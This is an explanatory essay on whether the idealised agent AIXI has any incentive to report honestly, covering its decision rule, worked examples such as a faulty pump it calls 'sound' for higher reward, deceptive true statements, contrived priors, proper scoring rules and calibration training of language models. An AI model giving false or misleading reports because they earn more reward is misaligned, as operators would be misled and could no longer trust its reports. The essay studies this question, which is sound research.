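# Does AIXI Have Any Incentive to Be Honest?

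## AIXI and what it would mean for it to be honest

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out ignorant of its environment and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, covers how to forecast a sequence without knowing what generates it, and sequential decision theory covers how to act when the probabilities are known. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers study it as a model of what a reward-seeking agent would do if computing power were no obstacle.

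People could ask such an agent questions. It might receive a camera feed and display text on a screen, which they would read as claims about the world. Honesty is a relation between what an agent reports and what it believes, though "belief" has an exact but narrow meaning for AIXI. The question is whether anything in AIXI's design pushes the text towards what it believes.

### The loop and the decision rule

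Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a perception made up of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Rewards can be rare. In Hutter's chess example, the agent receives 1 when it wins a game and nothing for the earlier moves. He expects humans to be part of the environment, since they want to dictate what counts as good.

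He models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write on tapes. One shared tape carries actions to the environment and another carries perceptions back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent can learn what happens inside the environment only through observations and rewards.

In this set-up, statements are actions like any others. An action can be a limb movement or an image on a monitor, and a report is an action that somebody interprets as a statement about the world.

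Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line, which is easier to follow in two. Write $e_i$ for the perception in cycle $i$, that is, the observation $o_i$ together with the reward $r_i$. The action in cycle $k$ is then

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,[r_k + \dots + r_m] \; W(a_1 e_1 \dots a_m e_m)$$

where $W$ is the combined weight of all the hypotheses that fit a given course of events:

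$$W(a_1 e_1 \dots a_m e_m) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The 2003 paper contains the same rule in other letters. The definition of $W$ is the place to start.

Each $q$ is a program that represents one hypothesis about the environment. $U$ is a universal machine, which can run any program. The last sum includes only the programs that output exactly the perceptions $e_1 \dots e_m$ when $U$ runs them with the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$ as input. By cycle $k$, AIXI has already received the earlier perceptions, so the sum excludes any program that would have output different ones. AIXI learns by eliminating hypotheses in this way and has no other training procedure.

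The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of a program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long, so each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are the universal prior, a numerical form of Occam's razor. Each weight is the probability of producing that program by flipping a fair coin for every bit. Even a long, contrived program keeps some weight as long as it is consistent with the history.

The bracket $[r_k + \dots + r_m]$ is the total reward from the present cycle to cycle $m$, the last one AIXI considers. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum represents AIXI's choice of the best action given what it has seen by then. They must be in chronological order because later choices depend on earlier observations. A chess player similarly thinks through a move, the possible replies, and the best answer to each reply.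 The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action with the highest expected total.

As a toy example, suppose AIXI forecasts the weather by displaying "rain" or "dry", and only two programs have survived so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. (In reality infinitely many survive, and the plausible ones would be far longer.) The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so if the shorter one outputs rain tomorrow and the longer one outputs a dry day, AIXI's probability for rain is 0.8. Suppose also that both programs output a reward of 1 after a correct forecast and 0 after a wrong one, and that tomorrow is the last day before the horizon. Displaying "rain" then has an expected reward of 0.8 and displaying "dry" has 0.2, so AIXI displays "rain". The programs generate the rewards along with the weather, so AIXI predicts the reward for each possible report in the same way it predicts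 rain.

The horizon is the only significant arbitrary choice that Hutter finds in AIXI's definition. An agent that looked only one cycle ahead would play terrible chess. It would also judge a false report only by its immediate reward, whereas an agent with a longer horizon would consider what happens after somebody finds out. An infinite horizon causes a different problem. Hutter imagines an agent that can earn $l$ days of holiday by first working $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row. If it lives forever, it can always do better by working a little longer first, so it never takes the holiday and gets no reward. A large finite horizon avoids this problem.

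### How good its predictions become

Solomonoff's central result concerns a predictor that only watches. Call the true probability distribution behind a binary sequence $\mu$, and call the weighted mixture of all programs $\xi$. At each step, take the squared difference between the probability that $\xi$ gives to the next bit and the probability that $\mu$ gives to it. In Hutter's statement of the theorem, the expected total of these differences over all time is at most

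$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$$

plus a constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that comes to about 347. An infinite sum can stay under a finite bound only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones. The one assumption about $\mu$ is that some program computes it.

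*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short argument for why mixtures predict so well. The probability a mixture assigns to a sequence is at least the probability any one of its members assigns, multiplied by that member's weight. So if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$, the mixture's cumulative logarithmic loss (a standard penalty for giving low probability to what happens) exceeds the true hypothesis's own loss by at most 100 bits, however long the sequence runs.

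AIXI uses the same kind of mixture with its own actions as inputs, and the convergence result still holds. Given the actions AIXI takes, its probabilities for future observations and rewards approach the true ones. This guarantee covers only the path AIXI actually follows, but Hutter points out that good choices also require accurate estimates of what would happen after the alternatives. An AIXI that has always answered a question the same way may be poor at predicting how a different answer would be received.

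In his starkest example, the agent's first action leads either to reward forever or to none, and nothing beforehand shows which. No agent can do well in both versions of this environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a badly chosen prior can also keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. So it is much safer to assume that AIXI makes accurate predictions about the course it is on than that it makes good decisions.

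### An agent that no computer can run

No algorithm can compute a predictor this general. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because this procedure generates it, but the predictor never learns it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence must therefore be incomputable.

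AIXI inherits the problem and adds to it. Some incomputable quantities are limit-computable, which means that an algorithm can keep revising its answer and eventually come close to the right one, although nobody can tell when it has. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not even limit-computable by default. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and such ties are hard to detect. Another is that, with an infinite horizon, the usual definition of value conditions on the agent's surviving forever. The paper also gives a limit-computable version, which chooses actions within a small margin of the best and uses a revised definition of value.

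Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI "can only serve as an ideal". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its authors, still treats it as one, placing Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Sterkenburg is more sceptical about what an incomputable predictor can teach people who design learning algorithms.

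The idealisation is still useful for studying honesty. When a real system reports something false, poor reasoning could always be the cause. AIXI learns everything from its evidence that its prior allows, so if it reports something other than what it believes, the cause must be what it maximises.

### Belief, honesty and deception

Hutter treats the mixture's probabilities as degrees of belief. AIXI's degree of belief that it will rain tomorrow is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs in which it rains, which is 0.8 in the toy case. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) sets two conditions for ascribing beliefs to an AI system. The beliefs should predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently, and they should correspond naturally to the computations that cause that behaviour. AIXI's probabilities fit both conditions. Evans and colleagues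 thought it unclear whether language models of the time, such as GPT-3, had any beliefs in this sense, whereas AIXI's beliefs can be identified with a term in its formula.

By one definition, a system is honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if it states only what is true. AIXI's beliefs come in degrees, so its report counts as honest if it states either the outcome AIXI thinks most probable or the probability AIXI assigns. Reporting the probability is the stricter standard, because an agent that assigns rain a probability of 0.55 and says only "rain" would convey far more confidence than it has.

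A report can be honest without being true. Suppose AIXI gives rain a probability of 0.8 and displays "rain", but the next day is dry. The report was false, but it was honest because it matched what AIXI expected. Now suppose the operator is a hotel owner who rewards cheerful forecasts. AIXI still gives rain a probability of 0.8 but displays "dry", and the day happens to be dry, so the dishonest report turns out to be true. Someone who checked only these two forecasts against the weather would mark the honest one wrong and the dishonest one right.

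A report is deceptive when the agent selects it because it will produce a false belief in a listener. AIXI selects everything for reward, so for AIXI this must mean that the extra reward comes through the listener's false belief. Evans and colleagues note that true statements can deceive. If a guest asks about tomorrow's weather and AIXI displays "the last three days were dry", the sentence may be true, and AIXI may be certain of it, while the guest responds by cancelling a taxi that AIXI expects the guest to need. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie without reference to belief, as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth.

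Evans and colleagues describe two loopholes in honesty. A system that makes no statements is trivially honest, so honesty alone does not ensure that anyone gets an answer. A system under pressure both to be honest and to state a falsehood could do both by coming to believe the falsehood. AIXI cannot use the second loophole directly, because its formula determines its beliefs from its history. It can influence them only through actions that change what it later observes.

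### Facts that never reach the agent

This notion of belief works well for anything that will show up in AIXI's perceptions but is strained for anything that won't. Suppose the hotel owner asks whether the cellar is flooded, and AIXI has no camera there. One surviving program might simulate the building floor by floor and contain a number for the water level in the cellar. Another might produce the same images using regularities among pixels, with nothing that corresponds to a cellar. Both are perfectly good hypotheses about what AIXI will see.

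To extract AIXI's probability that the cellar is flooded, someone would have to decide which internal states of each program count as a flooded cellar. Different decisions would give different probabilities, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify how to decide. Without an agreed method, there is no agreed account of what AIXI believes, and so no clear standard for whether its answer is honest.

The question can sometimes be replaced with a similar one about observations. If AIXI controls a camera on wheels, it assigns a probability to seeing water after driving the camera downstairs. This helps when somebody is willing to look. If AIXI never drives the camera downstairs, the convergence theorem does not guarantee that its estimate is accurate, because the theorem only covers predictions about the actions AIXI actually takes.

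In the more ordinary case, AIXI can observe a fact that the person asking cannot. Suppose AIXI has a camera in the cellar and the owner does not. The flood is then a latent variable for the owner, who cannot observe it directly, while AIXI has a definite belief about what the camera shows. Honesty is well defined here, but the owner cannot check whether AIXI is being honest. Research on eliciting latent knowledge studies this situation.

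### Intrinsic and instrumental incentives

An incentive to be honest is intrinsic if honesty is part of what the agent maximises, and instrumental if honesty only happens to bring more reward. When the operator rewards correct forecasts and AIXI expects rain, it has an instrumental incentive to display "rain". If the hotel owner then takes over and gives a reward of 1 for every "dry" whatever the weather, that incentive disappears once AIXI has seen enough to expect the new rewards, although its definition and its belief about rain have not changed. An agent with an intrinsic incentive would still lose some of what it maximises by displaying "dry", even if the reward were large enough to make it do so.

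A designer might try to supply the missing incentive by making AIXI's reward depend on honesty. The incentive would still be instrumental, because AIXI receives the reward as a number from the environment and must also predict what will earn it in the future.

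## Why AIXI's decision rule gives no weight to truth

A report can influence AIXI's choice only through two parts of the decision rule, both of which concern what AIXI will observe afterwards.

### Where a report enters the formula

Hutter also writes the rule one cycle at a time, which makes the route easier to see. Let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ a report that AIXI might display next. The expected total reward of displaying it is

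$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid h,a)\,\big[\,r + V(hae)\,\big]$$

Here $P(e \mid h,a)$ is the probability that AIXI's mixture of programs assigns to perception $e$ after AIXI displays $a$, and $r$ is the reward contained in $e$. $V(hae)$ is the most reward AIXI can expect from the next cycle up to its horizon, with $a$ and $e$ added to the history. AIXI displays the report with the highest $Q$.

The report appears in $P$ because the surviving programs take it as input before they output the next perception. It appears again in $V$ because later perceptions can depend on it, for instance if somebody remembers what AIXI displayed. Nothing else in the expression depends on $a$. So if two reports lead to the same probabilities for all of AIXI's later observations and rewards, they have the same $Q$, even if one is true and the other false. If a false report has the higher $Q$, AIXI displays it.

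To give weight to truth, the decision rule would need another term, perhaps a bonus whenever the report matches what $P$ makes most probable. Calculating that bonus would require assigning a meaning to each output, which Hutter's definition doesn't do. It treats outputs only as members of a finite set, with all strings of length $2^{16}$ as one example. Adding the bonus would also change what AIXI maximises, making it a different agent.

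### The faulty pump

Suppose an operator asks AIXI whether a pump is sound or faulty, and AIXI is 90% sure that it is faulty. The operator dislikes repairs. He pays a reward of 1 when AIXI displays "sound" and 0.2 when it displays "faulty", and he never looks at the pump. AIXI has learned these payments from experience. To keep the example small, assume that the report affects nothing else, so a breakdown costs AIXI no reward later. The expected rewards are then

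$$Q(\text{sound}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1$$

$$Q(\text{faulty}) = 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.2$$

AIXI displays "sound", which it believes is probably false. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 multiply the same payment in each line, so they don't affect the comparison. If AIXI were instead 90% sure that the pump was sound, it would display the same word for the same reward, and the report would happen to be honest.

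Now suppose the operator gives a reward of 1 for either word. Both reports then have the same expected reward, so only the tie-breaking rule can decide between them. Hutter suggests choosing the lexicographically smallest option, which for words means the first in alphabetical order. AIXI would then honestly display "faulty", but with a French operator and the words "bonne" and "défectueuse", it would dishonestly display "bonne".

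Someone could build a version of AIXI that can display only what it believes. When the operator rewards "sound" more highly, this version receives a reward of 0.2 where AIXI receives 1. Genewein and colleagues note that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although other agents may do better in particular environments. So the honest version's average reward can at most equal AIXI's, and it is lower if there is any real chance of a situation where a false report earns more reward.

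The operator can't get around this by rewarding sincerity itself, because in Hutter's framework the environment receives only AIXI's outputs. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) applies this point to decisions. It proves an impossibility theorem using an environment that gives little reward for a decision the agent was confident of making. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because the framework prevents AIXI's reward from depending on how sure AIXI was of its own choice.

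By the same reasoning, the reward cannot depend directly on how sure AIXI is about the pump. An operator who has seen everything AIXI has seen could estimate what it ought to believe and reward reports that agree with the estimate. But AIXI's probabilities are incomputable, so he could only approximate them, and AIXI would be rewarded for matching his estimate. The paper adds that critics find this restricted framework unrealistic. A physical machine is part of the world, and people might be able to inspect its memory.

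### Exchanging two words

The universal prior might also favor truth. If environments that reward truth generally had shorter programs than those that reward falsehood, AIXI would start out expecting honesty to earn more reward.

An argument about relabelling limits how large this advantage could be. Neither Hutter nor Leike makes this argument, but Hutter states the standard fact it rests on, that recoding objects by a reversible, computable rule changes the length of their shortest descriptions by at most a constant.

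Let $q$ be any program that models an environment with an operator and a screen. Adding a short piece of code that swaps AIXI's outputs "sound" and "faulty" before $q$ receives them creates a second environment, in which AIXI gets for "sound" whatever it would have got for "faulty" in the first, and vice versa. If the added code is $c$ bits long, the new program has $2^{-c}$ times the weight of $q$, whatever $q$ is.

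A slightly longer program can reward dishonesty without changing what the words mean. This addresses the objection that the second environment merely swaps the meanings of the two words, so that honesty still earns more reward there. The program runs two copies of $q$, one with AIXI's actual outputs and one with the two words exchanged, and passes on the observations from the first copy and the rewards from the second. People in this environment read and react to the words as usual, but AIXI receives the reward that the opposite report would have earned. If an honest report about the pump earned 0.8 more than a dishonest one in the original environment, it earns 0.8 less here.

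Every environment that rewards an honest report therefore has a counterpart that rewards the dishonest one. The counterpart has at least $2^{-c}$ times the original's weight, where $c$ is now the length of this longer code. The same construction turns environments that reward dishonesty into ones that reward honesty, so the prior can favour truth by a factor of at most $2^c$.

This does not prove that the prior is neutral. If $c$ is 20, the factor is about a million, and the prior could favor or disfavor truth by up to that amount. But $c$ depends on how the universal machine encodes programs, and it does not grow with the complexity of the world AIXI is in. Evidence will usually outweigh any such bias. Once the operator has rewarded each word a few times, AIXI has eliminated the programs that predicted those rewards incorrectly.

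### Priors that dictate the report

AIXI does not always see the evidence that would correct its prior. The prior depends on the choice of universal machine. For pure prediction this choice matters only slightly, because changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Hutter thought in 2003 that the choice mattered only slightly for AIXI too, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

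Leike and Hutter first consider an AIXI with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles and two possible outputs per cycle. They modify the universal machine so that every program begins with a key of $m$ bits, and the machine reverses AIXI's output in each cycle where the key contains a 1. All keys have equal weight, so the effect is like swapping "sound" and "faulty" in every possible pattern at once. Averaged over the keys, every sequence of outputs has the same consequences, so all reports tie for AIXI's whole life. What AIXI displays then depends on the tie-breaking rule, which Leike and Hutter regard as arbitrary. They concede that the machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

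A different prior can hold AIXI to a fixed habit. Choose any computable policy, such as displaying "sound" whenever the operator asks about the pump. Then define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture while AIXI follows the policy, and pays nothing ever again after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter combine this punishing environment with the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If 1 is the highest possible value of a policy, departing is worth at most

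$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

because the punishing environment contributes zero. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and the operator now wants to hear about faults, so he offers a reward of 1 for "faulty" and only 0.2 for "sound". An AIXI with this prior expects a reward per cycle of about 0.2 if it keeps displaying "sound" and less than 0.01 if it displays "faulty", so it does not switch. Its observations cannot change this, because the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions as long as AIXI obeys, and their relative weights therefore stay the same. AIXI would have a reason to try "faulty" only if its expected reward for obeying fell to nearly zero.

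A prior like this could also make AIXI honest. For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter extend the result to every policy, computable or not. One such policy is to report whatever the ordinary mixture makes most probable. While AIXI follows this policy, the punishing environment assigns the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture, so the reports would match AIXI's own beliefs. AIXI would be honest for its whole life, but only to avoid a punishment that may not exist.

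These priors are contrived, and AIXI with an ordinary programming language as its universal machine might behave nothing like this. The theorems show that a prior can be universal and still produce such behaviour, but they do not measure how likely it is. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. They also mention a partial remedy, making AIXI explore more than its formula recommends. An AIXI that occasionally displayed "faulty" anyway would find out that the operator rewards it for doing so.

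The paper also weakens one of the optimality results Hutter had proved for AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that when the class of environments contains all computable ones, every policy has it, including a policy of answering every question falsely. For any policy, they can construct environments that reward it and punish other policies.

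### Who has made the claim

There seems to be no standard published statement that AIXI has no incentive to be honest, perhaps because the claim follows so quickly from the formula. Hutter's overview *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI rational "in the sense of trying to maximize its future long-term reward", which implies the claim without mentioning honesty. Writers who worry about AIXI have mostly asked whether it would take control of its own reward.

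The closest statements concern AI agents in general. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli formally define one agent's incentive to deceive another, out of concern that agents might learn deceptive strategies in pursuit of their objectives. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably not change its own goals to make itself always honest, because being able to deceive is sometimes an advantage.

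That paper includes a game in which being able to lie helps an AGI even though nobody believes it. The AGI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, and one who knows it is weak destroys it. An attacker who is unsure just raids the fields, which does the AGI little harm. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, its words carry no information and the attacker always raids. If everyone knows it can't lie, it will announce a strong castle whenever it has one, so the attacker infers from its silence that the castle is weak and destroys it.

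Suppose the AGI's payoff is 1 if the attacker leaves, 0.9 after a raid and 0 if the castle falls. The AGI that can lie gets 0.9 every time, and the one that can't gets 0.5 on average. This result depends on the raid doing little damage. If a raid left the AGI with only 0.4, it would do better if it were unable to lie and everyone knew it.

This last case is consistent with the claim that an honest version of AIXI can at best match the original. That claim assumes both agents face the same environment, which responds only to what the agent does. In the castle game, the attacker also responds to what the AGI is capable of doing. In Hutter's framework, an attacker could judge AIXI's honesty only from its past behavior.

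### Three objections

AIXI's predictions become very good, but that alone doesn't make its reports accurate. It chooses its outputs by predicted reward, and it can predict the reward for a false report as well as for a true one. In the pump example, raising its confidence in the fault from 90% to 99.9% leaves both expected rewards unchanged. Many people say what they think unless they have a reason not to, but AIXI has no such default, because it compares every possible output afresh in each cycle. Better predictions can even make its reports less honest, by helping it find false reports that bring more reward. AIXI may also overlook an honest report that would bring more reward, since the guarantee of accuracy covers only the actions it takes.

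The extra effort of lying gives AIXI no reason to be honest. A liar has to invent details, keep them consistent with earlier lies and with what other people know, and remember who heard which story. This takes memory and computation, so another agent might settle on honesty because it is less work. But Hutter assumes unlimited computing power, and the formula evaluates every possible course of action up to the horizon before AIXI displays anything, whether or not the report it chooses is honest. AIXI's preference for simplicity doesn't favour honesty either, because the universal prior favours simple environments and doesn't penalise AIXI for having a complicated policy.

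Real agents have limited computing power, and so does AIXI*tl*, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, which competes with all agents whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle. Such limits favour policies that need less computation, and whether the honest policy needs less depends on the question. An elaborate lie might exceed the limits when the honest answer fits within them. However, a policy of always displaying "sound" is very short and needs no inference about the pump, while an honest report could require a long calculation from vibration readings and pressure logs. The chance of getting caught matters even without such limits, because it lowers the liar's expected reward. AIXI would take it into account, along with any audit or the value of a good reputation.

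The remaining objection, that a suitable reward would make AIXI honest, is correct. If the operator inspected the pump after each report and rewarded only correct ones, AIXI would display "faulty" for as long as it expected the inspections to continue. But the incentive would come from the environment, not the decision rule, so an operator who wants honest reports has to choose rewards that make the honest report the one with the highest expected reward.

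## Paying for accurate answers

The most direct way to give AIXI an incentive to be honest is to check each answer against the facts and reward the correct ones. Hutter analysed a simple version in which the agent guesses the next digit of a binary sequence.

### Guessing the next bit

In Hutter's set-up, the agent predicts the next bit in each cycle by outputting a 0 or a 1. The environment returns a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. It sends nothing else, because the agent can work out the true bit from its prediction and the reward.

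Hutter starts with an agent that already knows the probability distribution $\mu$ that generates the sequence. This agent maximizes its expected reward by naming whichever bit is more probable given the earlier ones, and no other way of predicting has fewer expected errors. This holds for any horizon, because the sequence continues in the same way whatever the agent guesses, and the agent learns the true bit even when it guesses wrong, so a worse guess now can't increase later reward. If honesty means naming the outcome the agent thinks most probable, this agent is honest in every cycle.

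AIXI doesn't know $\mu$ or that it is in a prediction game. Some of its programs describe environments that reward every guess of 1, or every guess that repeats the previous guess. Early on, AIXI might expect a reward with probability 0.9 if it guesses 1 and 0.8 if it guesses 0. These can't be the probabilities that the next bit is 1 and that it is 0, because they add up to more than 1. AIXI has to learn from the rewards it receives that they depend on guessing correctly.

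Hutter gives an error bound only for a special case, in which the sequence is deterministic and computable and AIXI looks just one cycle ahead. The total number of wrong guesses is then at most a constant times

$$2^{K(z)}$$

where $K(z)$ is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence $z$. The reasoning is that each wrong guess eliminates at least one program of about that length or shorter, and there are only about $2^{K(z)}$ of them.

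So AIXI eventually guesses every bit correctly, but under this bound that could take a very long time. For a sequence with a 20-bit program, $2^{K(z)}$ is about a million. Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, has a bound proportional to $K(z)$, because every error eliminates half of the programs. Hutter strongly suspected that AIXI has a similar bound and couldn't construct a sequence on which it did worse, but he had no proof. He left longer horizons, which most other tasks require, to future work.

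### From the likeliest answer to the probability

A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right leads an agent to give the answer it considers most likely, but not to report how confident it is. AIXI displays "rain" whether it gives rain a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, and someone deciding whether to move a wedding indoors would want to know which.

Asking for a number doesn't solve this unless the payment is right. Suppose AIXI reports a probability $p$ of rain, and the operator pays $p$ if it rains and $1-p$ if it stays dry. That looks fair, since it pays more for having put more probability on what happened. But if AIXI's real probability is 0.9, its expected reward is

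$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. AIXI would claim to be certain.

Squaring the error fixes the problem. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the loss $(p-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent's real probability is $q$, its expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

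as multiplying out both sides confirms. The term $q(1-q)$ doesn't contain the report, so the agent can reduce only $(p-q)^2$, and that is smallest when $p = q$. With a real probability of 0.9, reporting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09, reporting 1 has 0.10 and reporting 0.5 has 0.25. The operator can pay 1 minus the loss, and AIXI then does best by displaying exactly the probability it assigns.

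A reward formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. An agent that gives probability 1 to something that doesn't happen has an infinite loss, so an operator whose rewards must stay finite can't use this score unmodified.

The Brier score only weakly penalizes small departures from the honest report. Shifting the report by $\delta$ lowers expected reward by only $\delta^2$, so reporting 1 instead of an honest 0.9 loses just 0.01. If the operator also gives AIXI 0.02 for sounding certain, AIXI reports 1. Any other consequence of the report that is worth more than a few hundredths of reward can distort it in the same way.

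The proof also holds $q$ fixed while $p$ varies. It assumes that the report changes neither the event nor any later reward, and that somebody finds out what happened. To check a report about the faulty pump, the operator would at least have to look at the pump.

### Language models and the reward for guessing

Tests of language models award points under similar rules. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

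Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can make these errors without any incentive to deceive. But this stage of training doesn't explain why a model gives a date when it could have answered "I don't know". They blame that on how answers are graded.

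Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score below a passable answer containing made-up facts.

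They propose telling the model about a penalty in advance. For a chosen threshold $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability $c$ expects

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive exactly when $c > t$. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with 80% confidence then expects 0.2 points from answering, and one with 70% confidence expects to lose 0.2.

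Under ordinary grading, a model's guess can still be the date to which it assigns the highest probability, but the guess doesn't show how low that probability is. The penalty reveals only whether the model's confidence exceeds the threshold, though asking again with other thresholds would narrow down the confidence level. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would adjust their answers to the stated threshold.

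Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the incentive into training. Their model gives an answer and then a number $q$ for its confidence that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of $q$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward works out to

$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

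The model does best by setting $q = p$, which gives $p^2$, and choosing the answer with the highest $p$. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.36, and one with a 30% chance is worth 0.09.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier loss alone, a model could answer "banana" to every question with a confidence of 0 and lose nothing. The logarithmic score fails even with the reward for correctness added. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 on average for correctness but lose 0.69 on the confidence score, so the model would do better to answer "banana" with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for any proper scoring rule whose values stay within suitable limits.

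They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. They also tested the model on six other question sets, including mathematics and trivia.

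| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on. On unfamiliar questions, the correctness reward alone made calibration worse than before training, while the combined reward roughly halved the original calibration error.

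A model that gave every answer a confidence of 62% and was right 62% of the time would have no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Its average Brier loss would be about 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21, so its confidence did distinguish between answers, but only moderately. Calibration also measures only whether stated confidence matches accuracy, not whether it matches anything the model internally believes.

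Researchers have continued to build on this reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) starts from the same incentive to guess and trains models to reason about a distribution over answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes among its comparisons a reward based only on the Brier score. That reward trains the confidence but, as the "banana" example shows, gives the model no reason to prefer a correct answer. All of this work relies on questions with known answers, so it doesn't address cases where the evaluator doesn't know the answer.

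### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a quiz answer, a public forecast can change the facts. Suppose a newspaper publishes AIXI's probability that the town's petrol stations will run dry this weekend, and drivers read it and fill their tanks. If AIXI reports $p$, the probability of a shortage becomes $0.3 + 0.5p$, so a forecast of 0 leaves a 30% chance and a forecast of 1 raises it to 80%.

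AIXI now has no single belief about the shortage that it could simply state, because its probability depends on what it is about to report. One report matches the probability it produces. If AIXI reports 0.6, the probability becomes $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a report a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty. ("Performative" is the usual word for predictions that influence what they predict.)

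The Brier score doesn't elicit it. Putting $0.3 + 0.5p$ in place of $q$ in the earlier formula makes the squared terms cancel, and the expected loss is

$$0.3 - 0.1\,p$$

AIXI's honest report is a 0.6 probability of a shortage, which has an expected loss of 0.24. Its best report is 1, with an expected loss of 0.20. Reporting 1 raises the probability of a shortage from 0.6 to 0.8 but still overstates it.

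This happens because the agent's report now influences the event, so the agent can change $q(1-q)$, which measures how unpredictable the event is. Moving the report from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the probability of a shortage to 0.605. The report is then inaccurate by 0.005, which lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.000025. But the event also becomes slightly more predictable, which raises the expected reward by about 0.001, roughly forty times as much.

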